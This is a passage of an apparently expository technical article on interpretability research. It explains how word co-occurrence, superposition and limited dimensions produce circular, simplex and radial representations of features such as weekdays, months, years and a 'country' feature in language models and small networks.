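| Monday, Friday | 0.62 |
| Saturday, Sunday | −0.22 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | −0.90 |

A threshold of 0.2 separates the set exactly. Tuesday and Thursday, the two days beginning with T, are also neighbours here, though no cut could isolate them on a flat circle. Every pair of days is adjacent on exactly one of the three circles.

Some sets, such as {Monday, Tuesday, Thursday}, are not a run on any of the three circles, so a probe has to combine planes to find them. It always can, because the seven points fill six dimensions, so a probe can give 1 to any chosen set of days and 0 to the rest. But a probe for an arbitrary set can be sensitive to noise, because the gap between the chosen days and the rest may be small. For Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the gap on the third circle is 0.27, compared with 0.51 for three consecutive days on the first.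 A probe trained on noisy activations might therefore fail on alternate days and succeed on consecutive ones, even though both are linearly readable.

### The simplex, and the objection that everything is one

If every pair of different days co-occurred equally often, C would have one value at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the three eigenvalues would be equal. The days would then form a regular simplex, each equally far from every other. The circle and the regular simplex are thus two ends of one range, and the relative sizes of the harmonics determine where a variable falls between them. (With only three categories there is a single harmonic, so the circle and the simplex are the same triangle.)

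Geometers use "simplex" more loosely for any k points that fill k − 1 dimensions, such as the corners of a lopsided tetrahedron. In that sense the weekdays in the example already form a simplex. They also form a circle, because a simplex with unequal harmonics looks like a circle from the right angle. This matters for a well-known result that seems to conflict with the circles. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) found that categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form simplices in the model Gemma-2B.

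Park and colleagues worked with the model's unembeddings. A language model stores one of these vectors for each token, and it scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's unembedding with the model's final activation. They first whitened the unembeddings, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction. For each category, they then looked for a vector whose dot product is the same with every word in the category and zero with every other word. This vector has a definite length as well as a direction, so each category is a point, and a variable with four values is represented by the solid with its four points as corners. They proved that k categories give a simplex with k corners if, for any probabilities one chooses for the categories, there are contexts in which the model produces those probabilities.

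The experiments used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Words held out when estimating their category's vector had projections close to 1 on it, as predicted, and random words had projections close to 0. The theory also predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the vector from "animal" to "mammal", because making a text more about animals should not change which animal it is about.

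Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raised the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated words, and got simplices again. They also replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones, and the animal categories still formed a simplex. This is partly because Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, and a few points in so large a space almost never fit in fewer dimensions than they could span, so they form a simplex. Golechha and colleagues add that whitening makes simplices even easier to get, because it pushes the token vectors closer to perpendicular. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make the vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would satisfy the theorem. Even without whitening, two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly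 perpendicular, with a cosine that is typically only about 0.02.

Kiho Park replied in the comments under an earlier version of the criticism, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, agreeing that the original experiments lacked baselines and describing new ones. When the researchers shuffled the words among the vectors, the right angles between parent and child categories remained, because a child's words are a subset of its parent's. When they estimated parent and child from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled words but remained for the real ones. This is a good answer to the objection about hierarchy, but Park didn't answer the one about simplices. He said only that the paper's contribution was to define vectors with a length, from which the shapes follow. One reader repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary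 and found simplices whose corners lay nearer the centre than those of the animal categories, so a shape's size may carry information that its type doesn't.

The right angles may not need a special mechanism either. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applied the same kind of calculation to a tree, assuming that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet. The leading eigenvectors split the tree from coarse to fine, for example separating plants from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. Vectors built from this assumption alone reproduced the near-right angles between parents and children, but not when children were assigned to random parents. The same coarse-to-fine pattern also appeared in Gemma's unembeddings, with or without whitening.

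The training objective can also produce simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, the tendency of a classification network's final layer to move its categories to the corners of a simplex, and later extensions to next-token prediction. So a simplex near a model's output can come from word statistics, from the pressure to tell outputs apart, or from having many dimensions. The inequality between the harmonics distinguishes the weekdays from a random list of seven words. Whitening reduces this inequality, and whitening the seven weekday vectors by themselves would remove it entirely. Testing for simplices after whitening is therefore a poor way to decide whether a variable is circular.

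### Years, maps and linear readouts

Years do not wrap round, so their part of M is not circulant, although its entries may still depend only on the interval. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too for an exponential C. With the first year at −1 and the last at 1, the coordinates are alternately sines and cosines of position, with sizes

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²) )

as before, except that the frequencies kₙ are no longer whole multiples of π. The first, for example, satisfies

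k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁)

With σ = 1, the first coordinate completes about 0.65 of a cycle over the whole period and the second about 1.05. The first mostly rises from the early years to the late ones, while the second is low at both ends and high in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. This explains the loop of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. Those years do not repeat, so a loop on a plot is not enough to show that a variable is cyclic.

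Plotting any two coordinates against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The higher frequencies have smaller amplitudes, so in three dimensions the curve of years looks like a bent ribbon with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted Lissajous curves in embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 made from Wikipedia. The curves had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in a great many articles. These kinks support the theory because a local break in the text's symmetry produced a local distortion of the curve.

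The theory fits the spacing of years in GPT-2 less well. If co-occurrence depended only on the number of years between two dates, equal intervals should take up roughly equal lengths of the curve, except near its ends. Modell and colleagues instead reported roughly logarithmic spacing. The symmetry might hold on a logarithmic scale, but the derivation does not supply that scale, so it would have to be assumed.

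The same waves explain why linear probes can read off a date or a location from a curved arrangement. Position along a line is itself a function that one can build by adding sine waves, in the way that a Fourier series builds a sawtooth. The best linear probe on the leading components computes the first few terms of that series, and its error is whatever the missing terms would have contributed. For a one-dimensional variable with R harmonics available, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error, as a fraction of the variable's total variation, is at most about

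6 / (π²R)

Ten harmonics bring it down to 6 per cent or less. For a two-dimensional variable such as location on a map, the bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of components, so halving it takes about four times as many components.

They tested this by training probes on 60 years from the period 1900–2020 and evaluating them on the remaining 60, with 100 random splits for each number of components. The training error fell at the predicted rate. When the number of components reached 60, the probes could fit their training years perfectly, but their error on the other years peaked. Penalizing large weights removed this peak. Accurate linear decoding of a year therefore doesn't show that the years lie along a straight line, because a linear probe can also recover the year from a curve that bends many times.

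### How closely trained models match

For the main comparison, Karkada and colleagues counted how often words appeared within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They fitted σ to these counts, not to the embeddings, so they could not adjust the predicted shapes afterwards. The months formed the predicted loop in both the word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and embeddings of the 365 dates followed the predicted Lissajous curves. For the 48 contiguous American states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as the two-dimensional version of the theory predicts.

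Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the match for months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The average value of M for each interval between months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among individual pairs, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. The months' positions in the first four components had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted positions, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second; perfect symmetry would give 30 and 60.

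The agreement for word embeddings tests only how closely the counts follow the symmetry. Both teams computed their embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M, without running word2vec, and those eigenvectors must be waves if the counts have the symmetry. The language model is a more demanding test, because nobody has proved that its training amounts to factorising M.

Gemma passed that test, with some exceptions that word counts do not explain. Its tokenizer splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the states, the researchers left out the first component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names. The word "May", which is also a verb, sits off the circle in Wikipedia embeddings and in every layer of Gemma when the prompt is the month alone. When the month follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades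 from layer to layer. This cannot happen in a static word embedding, which has one vector for both senses, and Karkada and colleagues say they have no theory of this fading.

Storan and colleagues extended the derivation from cycles to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, transposing the chords or systematically exchanging major and minor leaves their co-occurrence roughly unchanged, and the resulting embeddings reproduce the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how musical keys relate. In Mistral Large 2, the positions of 188 stars and constellations form a sphere with its own higher harmonics, and these positions match the true sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. The source of that sphere is less certain. The researchers found no trace of it in the 17-million-token Wikipedia sample. They did find it in four stargazing guides, but they had selected them from 24 astronomy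 books because their word counts correlated with the positions of the stars.

Two of the theory's simplifications affect the sizes of the harmonics. The first is the assumption that M has no negative eigenvalues, when about half are negative in Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues report that the predicted frequencies and relative sizes are still right, but the overall scale is usually wrong. The second is the exponential curve, which fails at distance zero, where it should give a word's association with itself. They point out that this adds the same amount to every eigenvalue without changing their order. But it does change their proportions. In the weekday example, raising C(0) from 1 to 2 would cut the first circle's share of the variance from 61 to 45 per cent and make the week look more like a simplex, without changing how often any two different days appear together.

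The theory applies only to families of words with this kind of symmetry, and Storan and colleagues expect that many have none. The derivation also assumes that embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce M in full. The months' arrangement then depends only on co-occurrences between months. Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions, and Karkada and colleagues found that the circle remained in such embeddings even after they removed every co-occurrence of two months from the counts.

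## Related words, limited dimensions and the stability of the circle

The circle remains even without the month-with-month counts, which is surprising because its derivation starts from them. Karkada and colleagues removed these counts by setting each to the level expected by chance. This makes all 144 month-with-month entries of M zero, including each month's association with itself. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months were still in calendar order, and the dot products between their vectors were close to the original values in M.

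The order must have come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". December and January have similar associations with many such words. If two vectors have the same dot products with enough other vectors to span the space, they are the same vector. December and January therefore end up close together, even though the table no longer links them directly.

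### The time of year as a hidden variable

Karkada and colleagues describe this with a model that has one hidden variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a season tᵢ in which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is a symmetric bump that peaks at zero and averages zero over the year. The model assumes that t is the only thing connecting the words, so that at any given time of year they occur independently. Two words with similar seasons still co-occur more often than chance, because both are common at the same time. Averaging over the year gives

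P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) g(u + Δ) over the year. Suppose, for example, that g is a cosine wave and that each word is 50 per cent more common than average at its peak and 50 per cent less common half a year later. Two words with the same season then co-occur 12.5 per cent more often than chance, and two words with opposite seasons 12.5 per cent less often. Words three months apart co-occur exactly as often as chance.

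The excess depends only on the interval between the two seasons. For the months alone, Karkada and colleagues had to assume this symmetry, but here it follows from the hidden variable and holds for every seasonal word. If N such words are spread evenly over the year, their part of M is circulant and its eigenvectors are again waves, but each wave now runs through all N words.

### Why the deletion changes so little

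In the cosine example, the eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave is about N/16, where N is the number of words. With only the twelve months, it is 0.75, and deleting the month-with-month entries reduces it to zero. With 1,200 seasonal words, it is 75. Multiplying by M then replaces each month's value with a weighted sum over all 1,200 words, only twelve of which are months, so deleting the month-with-month entries lowers the result by 1 per cent.

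In general, the effect of the deletion depends on how large the change is relative to the gaps between eigenvalues. The eigenvalues and the gaps grow in proportion to N, while the deletion always affects the same 144 entries. If the change is much smaller than the gaps, it barely moves the eigenvalues, by Weyl's theorem, or the eigenvectors, by the Davis–Kahan theorem. An embedding with a fixed number of dimensions keeps only the leading eigenvectors, so with enough seasonal words, the deletion barely changes it. The higher harmonics are less stable because their eigenvalues are smaller and closer together.

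This also explains why the experiment used far fewer dimensions than words. In a similar case, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) removed all the direct co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, and analogies between those pairs still worked almost as well as before. The deletion added noisy eigenvectors, but these entered the embedding only at high dimension, where they eventually broke the analogies.

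Real words differ in many ways besides season. Karkada and colleagues extended the model by also giving each word yes-or-no attributes, such as being plural or royal. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their contributions to its logarithm add, and the seasonal waves remain eigenvectors in their own subspace.

To test whether seasonal words carry the order of the months, they built a much smaller table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-with-month entries set to zero. The months came out in order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order. So the circle does not appear automatically whenever the months are embedded with other words.

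The researchers selected the seasonal words by measuring how strongly each word's association with the months rises and falls over the year. The ten-word result therefore shows that a few well-chosen words are enough, but not that such words are common. However, the original experiment used the whole vocabulary without any selection, and randomly chosen words also improved the reconstruction as their number grew, though more slowly than the 100 most seasonal words. For those, the error fell in proportion to 1/√H, where H is the number of words used, so four times as many words halve the error.

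Karkada and colleagues edited the counts rather than the text. Deleting every sentence that names two months would be a harsher test, because it would also remove some of the links between months and words like "ski". They made the deletion only for word embeddings, so they did not test whether a language model would keep its circle.

### Overlap that helps reconstruction

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues reach the month circle from superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer dimensions and then try to reproduce it. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text and recorded only which of 10,000 common words appeared there. The network gives word i a direction wᵢ in a space of m dimensions, and its estimate of whether the word was present is

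ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i was present and 0 if not, and bᵢ is a learned constant. The sum runs over all the other words and is the interference from those whose directions overlap with wᵢ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

If the words were unrelated, this interference would be noise, and the network would do best to keep the overlaps small and use a negative bᵢ to cut off the remaining interference. But words in real text are correlated. If "December" appears in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to appear too, so an overlap between their directions adds useful evidence. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

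The simplest case has twelve months, two dimensions and no ReLU. Suppose that, after subtracting averages, the months present in each passage always follow a once-a-year wave. The best solution places the twelve directions on a circle of radius √(1/6), or about 0.41. Each month's own term then supplies one-sixth of the correct value, and the overlaps with the other months supply the remaining five-sixths. The squared lengths of the directions total 2, compared with 12 if each month had a direction of length 1 and relied on the ReLU to remove interference.

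In general, the sum of the squared weights is about m for the solution that exploits correlations and about the number of represented features for the one that filters interference. Weight decay, a training penalty on this sum, should therefore favour the first. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the second sum would be up to ten times as large as the first.

The researchers used artificial data with twelve months to test how the number of dimensions affects the arrangement. For each sample, they picked a time of year and switched on each month with a probability that was higher the closer the month was to that time. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the months in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs, with the two months in each pair pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, each month had its own dimension at right angles to the rest. The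 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why opposite pairs suit a ReLU. When two features share one dimension and are rarely active, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly, but a linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

On the Wikipedia data, an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions arranged the months in a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder explained 98 per cent of the variation in the months, although no two of their directions were at right angles. The network therefore used constructive interference for the months and hardly needed its ReLU to recover them.

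For example, when "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's estimate was 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Christmas", interference from other words, including "December", brought the estimate closer to 1. If a passage names all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel because they point in directions all around the circle, so a list of months does not make the network falsely detect "Christmas".

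The evidence on weight decay is less direct. In plots of the whole vocabulary, words clustered by meaning at 200 dimensions, the clusters weakened at 800, and weight decay brought them back. These plots support the general argument but do not measure how weight decay affects the month circle. As the number of dimensions increased, the months lost their ordered structure before the Roman numerals did. Prieto and colleagues attribute such differences between groups of words partly to frequency, since common words receive more of the network's capacity.

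The team found ordered weekdays in a second collection of web text, and ordered months in a small transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far. That task is still closer to reconstruction than to predicting the next word.

Both accounts derive the order of the months from the same kind of correlation, but they differ on the role of limited dimensions. Word embeddings are trained to have dot products that match M, so the circle is part of the ideal solution however many dimensions there are. Limited dimensions matter only once someone has damaged the table. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce each word separately, so its ideal solution has no circle when there are enough dimensions, and the months form one only when dimensions or weights are scarce.

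The sizes of the harmonics should differ as well. In the twelve-month case, a linear autoencoder either keeps a harmonic at full size or drops it, unlike a word embedding. With four dimensions, the autoencoder's once-a-year and twice-a-year circles would therefore have the same radius. This contrast is less clear in a real vocabulary, because the months share their dimensions with thousands of other words.

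### Polygons with no calendar behind them

A ring of evenly spaced points can also form when the items are unrelated. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders of the same kind. When five features were independent, equally important and rarely active, the network placed them at the corners of a regular pentagon in its two dimensions.

Usually only one feature is active at a time. Positive overlaps between features then cause errors, but negative ones don't, because the ReLU sets them to zero. The features therefore spread out, much as electrons repelling each other on a sphere would. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31, which a negative bias can remove, and all the other overlaps are negative.

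In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the benefit and the drawback with three colours in a plane. Red, green and blue point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so any mixture of two can be recovered exactly. If mixtures of all three are allowed, different colours can have the same position. For example, a dark red with one-third red and no green or blue has the same position as a salmon with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue.

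The items arranged in a ring can also be training examples rather than features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), the network had two dimensions, 10,000 rare features and only a small set of random training examples. The examples formed a regular polygon, with one at each corner, while the directions of the features looked disordered. With much more data, the network instead placed five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the others. Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proves that regular polygons are critical points of the toy model's error, which gives a mathematical reason to expect them, since the slope of the error is zero at these points and training can stop there.

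With more dimensions, the features split into small groups in separate subspaces. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension with

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. The values clustered at particular fractions, such as 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. The researchers warned that such neat shapes might be partly peculiar to their toy model.

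Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, worked out why the shapes are so regular. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features each, the shares Dᵢ added up to approximately the number of dimensions, which is the most they can reach. The proof starts from the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. If the shares reach their maximum exactly, every direction is an eigenvector of F:

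F wᵢ = λ wᵢ

Features with different values of λ are then at right angles, so they do not interfere. Those with the same λ form a tight frame, a set of vectors that covers its subspace equally in all directions. Regular polygons and simplices are tight frames, and so are the other shapes from 2022. The theorem depends on the shares reaching their maximum, which Ivanov and colleagues have checked only in toy models.

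They hope this approach will preserve meaningful relationships, such as the order of the weekdays. But swapping the features' labels does not change F, which is one reason they chose it. Like the two scores Engels and colleagues used in their search, F can identify a heptagon but not whether the days follow calendar order. Checking the order requires the labelled overlaps between individual days.

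### How to tell the causes apart

The order of the labels is the simplest test of whether a shortage of dimensions alone explains the circle. If seven features are independent and otherwise identical, swapping any two leaves the training error unchanged, so all 360 circular orders are equally good and different training runs could settle on different ones. Researchers found the calendar order in GPT-2, Mistral and Gemma, so a shortage of dimensions is very unlikely to be the only cause. Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlations break this symmetry in their toy model. When they trained the network on three pairs of features, with the two members of each pair always occurring together, it placed the members of each pair side by side in a hexagon. When the features became active more often, each pair merged into a single direction.

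| | Co-occurrence, matched by word embeddings | Correlated words in a narrow autoencoder | Unrelated items in too few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order round the circle | Calendar | Calendar | Arbitrary |
| Spacing | Follows the counts | Follows the correlations | Even |
| Harmonics | Sizes set by the eigenvalues of M | Kept or dropped, in the simplest case | One in a plane, or all equal in a regular simplex |
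| With a dimension for every item | Circle remains | Circle disappears | Polygon disappears |

Spacing and harmonics provide a finer test. Co-occurrence predicts several circles of decreasing size, as in the earlier weekday example, while a polygon in a plane has only one. Unusual word counts explain the displacement of "May" and the kinks at the world wars, which a process that only spreads points evenly would not produce.

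The first two columns of the table are harder to separate in a language model, because both predict calendar order. Gemma 2 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,304 dimensions, too few to give each token a separate direction. But it is not trained to match M or to reproduce a list of words. Shi and colleagues conclude that the geometry alone does not determine which arrangement training will produce, and that researchers have to interpret a shape together with the training objective and the distribution of the features. For the months of the year, one could train models of different widths on the same text and see whether the circle fades as the width grows.

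Prieto and colleagues suggest first checking whether an arrangement matches the correlations in the data. They give an example where it doesn't, a network trained on modular addition that formed circles even though its inputs were uncorrelated.

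## Features encoded by distance from a centre

On the weekday circle, the angle gives the day, and the radius can show how strongly the day is present or shrink when the model is unsure of it. Some networks use distance for the category itself and leave the angle free for other information. This is a radial code. It needs a centre c and a subspace in which to measure distance. If P is the projection onto that subspace, an activation h lies at distance

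r = ‖P(h − c)‖

and each value of the variable has its own range of r. The points at roughly one distance form a shell. In a plane a shell is a ring, in three dimensions it is the surface of a ball, and on a line it is just two points, one on each side of the centre.

### Equal means and linear probes

No straight line can separate a cluster from a ring around it. More generally, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if all classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess.

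The proof is short. Let the predictor be b + Wh, and let L(η, z) be the loss for making prediction η when the true class is z. The loss must be convex in η, which means that the loss at an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses for training probes, both meet this condition. Let μ be the mean that the classes share. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction within any class is b + Wμ, so convexity gives

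average of L(b + Wh, z) over class z ≥ L(b + Wμ, z)

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that ignores h and always outputs b + Wμ, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse for cross-entropy, which is that the class means must be equal if no linear predictor beats a constant guess.

The theorem does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. Suppose half the points form a tiny cluster at the centre and half are spread evenly round a ring. A line just to the right of the cluster has the whole cluster on its left and almost half of the ring on its right, so it classifies nearly 75 per cent of the points correctly. Logistic regression would not produce this line, because a constant guess minimises its training loss. Researchers often score probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that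 a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. Any linear score puts half of the ring above the cluster and half below, so the AUC is 0.5, the chance level.

A linear probe can read the radius if it receives x² and y² as extra inputs and gives them equal weight. The centre does not have to be at zero, since

(x − a)² + (y − b)² = x² + y² − 2ax − 2by + a² + b²

is still a weighted sum of the coordinates and their squares, plus a constant. If the plane lies at an angle to the coordinate axes, the probe also needs products of different coordinates. A 64-dimensional layer has 2,080 squares and products, and a 4,096-dimensional layer has about 8.4 million, so it helps to reduce the number of dimensions first.

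A quadratic probe can fail too. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the theorem to polynomials. A polynomial of degree N cannot predict the class better than a constant if the classes have the same average for every product of up to N coordinates. For example, suppose one class lies on a ring of radius 1, and the other is divided equally between the centre and a ring of radius √2. The average r² is 1 for both classes, so no quadratic probe can distinguish them. Adding fourth powers to the probe solves this, because the average r⁴ is 1 for the first class and 2 for the second.

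### A classifier with one radial feature

In BlueDot's 2026 puzzle model, one feature has no direction of its own. The model starts with MiniLM, an existing encoder that turns a short text into 384 numbers. Five more layers then predict eight yes-or-no features, including whether the text is a question, expresses positive sentiment, or mentions a food, a person or a country. The puzzle is about the second of these five layers, which has 64 units and ends with a ReLU.

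One solver trained two probes for each feature, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. In another analysis, *solving the bluedot puzzle tais the velocity ring*, a linear probe for country was 99 per cent accurate at the first layer of the network being studied, 43 per cent at the second and 96 per cent at the third.

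To find the shape, a different solver trained a probe that had to compress the 64 numbers into a few before making its prediction. With only two numbers, it was 97.3 per cent accurate, about as accurate as a probe that used all 64. In the plane defined by these two numbers, sentences that mention a country formed four small groups near the centre, and the other sentences lay further out. The direction from the centre depended on food and sentiment. Direction alone predicted these with 98.3 and 98.0 per cent accuracy respectively, but predicted country with only 46.3 per cent.

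The same solver then changed each sentence's distance from the centre, keeping its direction and the other 62 dimensions fixed. Moving sentences without a country inward flipped the model's country prediction in 82.1 per cent of cases, and moving sentences with a country outward flipped it in 99.2 per cent. Predictions for the other seven features changed in only about 1 per cent of cases. When the solver gave every sentence the same position in the plane, accuracy for country fell to 50.1 per cent, while accuracy for the other features fell by at most about two percentage points. The model therefore uses this plane to predict country, and the layer holds no other copy of this information that the model can use.

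The inward moves may have failed more often because the probe's plane was not exactly the one the model uses. To check this, the solver calculated, for each sentence, the direction in which a small change would most affect the model's country output. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3 per cent of the variation in these directions. The plane they define had an overlap of 0.757 with the probe's plane, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18.

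### How the next layer recovers a linear signal

Before the second layer's ReLU, the model has both a linear and a radial copy of country. The linear copy is in 53 units whose values are negative for nearly every sentence, so the ReLU erases this copy by setting those values to zero. The radial copy survives, and classifying sentences by their distance from the centre was 93.1 per cent accurate before the ReLU and 94.8 per cent after it.

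The third layer turns this distance back into a linear signal with units that act as line detectors. If x is a sentence's position in the plane, each unit computes

ReLU(u · x − t)

where u is a direction and t an offset. The output is zero on one side of a line and rises steadily with distance on the other side. The 16 units that matter most for country face outward in different directions around the centre. A point near the centre activates few of them, but moving outward in any direction crosses some of the lines, so the sum of the outputs grows. The next layer only has to take a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold.

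A simple case shows why this sum approximates the radius. If K detectors have evenly spaced directions and no offset, a point at distance r produces a total of about Kr/π. With four detectors, the total for a given radius is up to 41 per cent larger at some angles than at others, but with sixteen the difference is only 2 per cent. The model's detectors are unevenly spaced, so its boundary is closer to an ellipse than a circle.

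### A slab or a disc

The solver who compared the AUCs described a different shape. This solver fitted a quadratic probe to the top eight principal components, with an AUC of 0.973, and looked for the axes along which its score curved most. One axis dominated, with an AUC of 0.944 on its own, and it pointed in nearly the same direction as the linear probe for food (a cosine of 0.87). The squared position along the food direction alone predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. On this account, sentences that mention a country fill a slab, the region between two parallel flat boundaries that cross the food axis. Invented positions on that axis illustrate the arrangement:

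| The sentence mentions | Position on the food axis | Position squared |
|---|---|---|
| A food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| A food only | 3 | 9 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

The mean position is zero both for sentences about a country and for those that aren't, so the theorem applies. This depends on the four kinds of sentence being about equally common, and the solver counted between 365 and 386 of each. If most sentences about countries had also been about food, the means would have differed and a linear probe could have recovered part of the signal. A linear probe could also read country if it were used only on food sentences.

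*Solving the bluedot puzzle* describes the representation as an "exclusive or" with food, which fits the same table. Mentioning a country moves a food sentence down the axis and any other sentence up. Multiplying each position by 1 for food sentences and −1 for the others gives 1 if the sentence mentions a country and 3 if it does not. After the solvers did this to the real activations, a linear probe for country reached 93 per cent. The "exclusive or" describes only the representation, since the country labels are unrelated to the food labels, and none of 63 logical combinations of two other features matched the country labels more than 51.2 per cent of the time.

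In both the slab and the disc descriptions, country sentences lie in the middle and one dimension contains most of the signal. The solver who found the disc reached 94.7 per cent accuracy with one dimension, compared with 97.3 per cent with two, since a disc seen edge-on is a segment in the middle of a line. A point that is central on the food axis but far out in the plane's other dimension would be inside the slab but outside the disc. The high AUC of the food axis implies that few sentences without a country lie there, so the sentences alone hardly distinguish the two shapes. The solver who found the disc therefore tested the model by placing activations at different points across the plane, and the model predicted "country" only inside a closed ellipse. This ellipse describes the model's rule better than the slab does, although the slab is a good description of where the sentences lie.

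The puzzle shows that a network can use a radial code, but not how often networks adopt one without being designed to. More than a hundred people submitted correct solutions, but they had labels for all eight features and knew that exactly one was unusual. Quirke and Belrose provide indirect evidence that differences in means are easier for networks to use. They edited image datasets so that every class had the same mean, and every kind of network they trained learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. However, they equalised the means of pixels, and the means of features inside a network might behave differently.

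### Position stored as length

Length-based codes can also appear without anyone designing them. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports one in networks trained to repeat a sequence. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and stores everything it has read in a single list of numbers, its state. These networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which a gate between 0 and 1 controls how much each new item changes each coordinate of the state. Each network read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30, then had to repeat them in order, receiving each symbol it produced as its next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 numbers in their state all learned the task, though the smallest repeated only 95 per cent of sequences perfectly.

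The team expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they replaced the contents of one subspace with those from another sequence and checked whether the output changed as predicted. They then tried the same with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Neither worked for the smallest networks, so they tested a third possibility, in which a symbol has the same direction everywhere and its length depends on its position. These are the percentages of successful edits:

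| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| One direction per symbol, length set by position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The idea for the third test came from the gates. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the state more weakly than the last. In simplified form, the state is

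h = x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …

where xⱼ is the vector for the jth symbol and γ is less than 1. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. With γ = 0.4, the sequence B, D, A becomes B + 0.4D + 0.16A. The output layer picks the strongest symbol, B. When B comes back as the next input, the network subtracts it, leaving 0.4D + 0.16A, and D is now the strongest. This works if γ is below 0.5, because everything after a symbol then adds up to less than the symbol itself. A toy model that the researchers built with γ = 0.4 solved the task perfectly in all five training runs.

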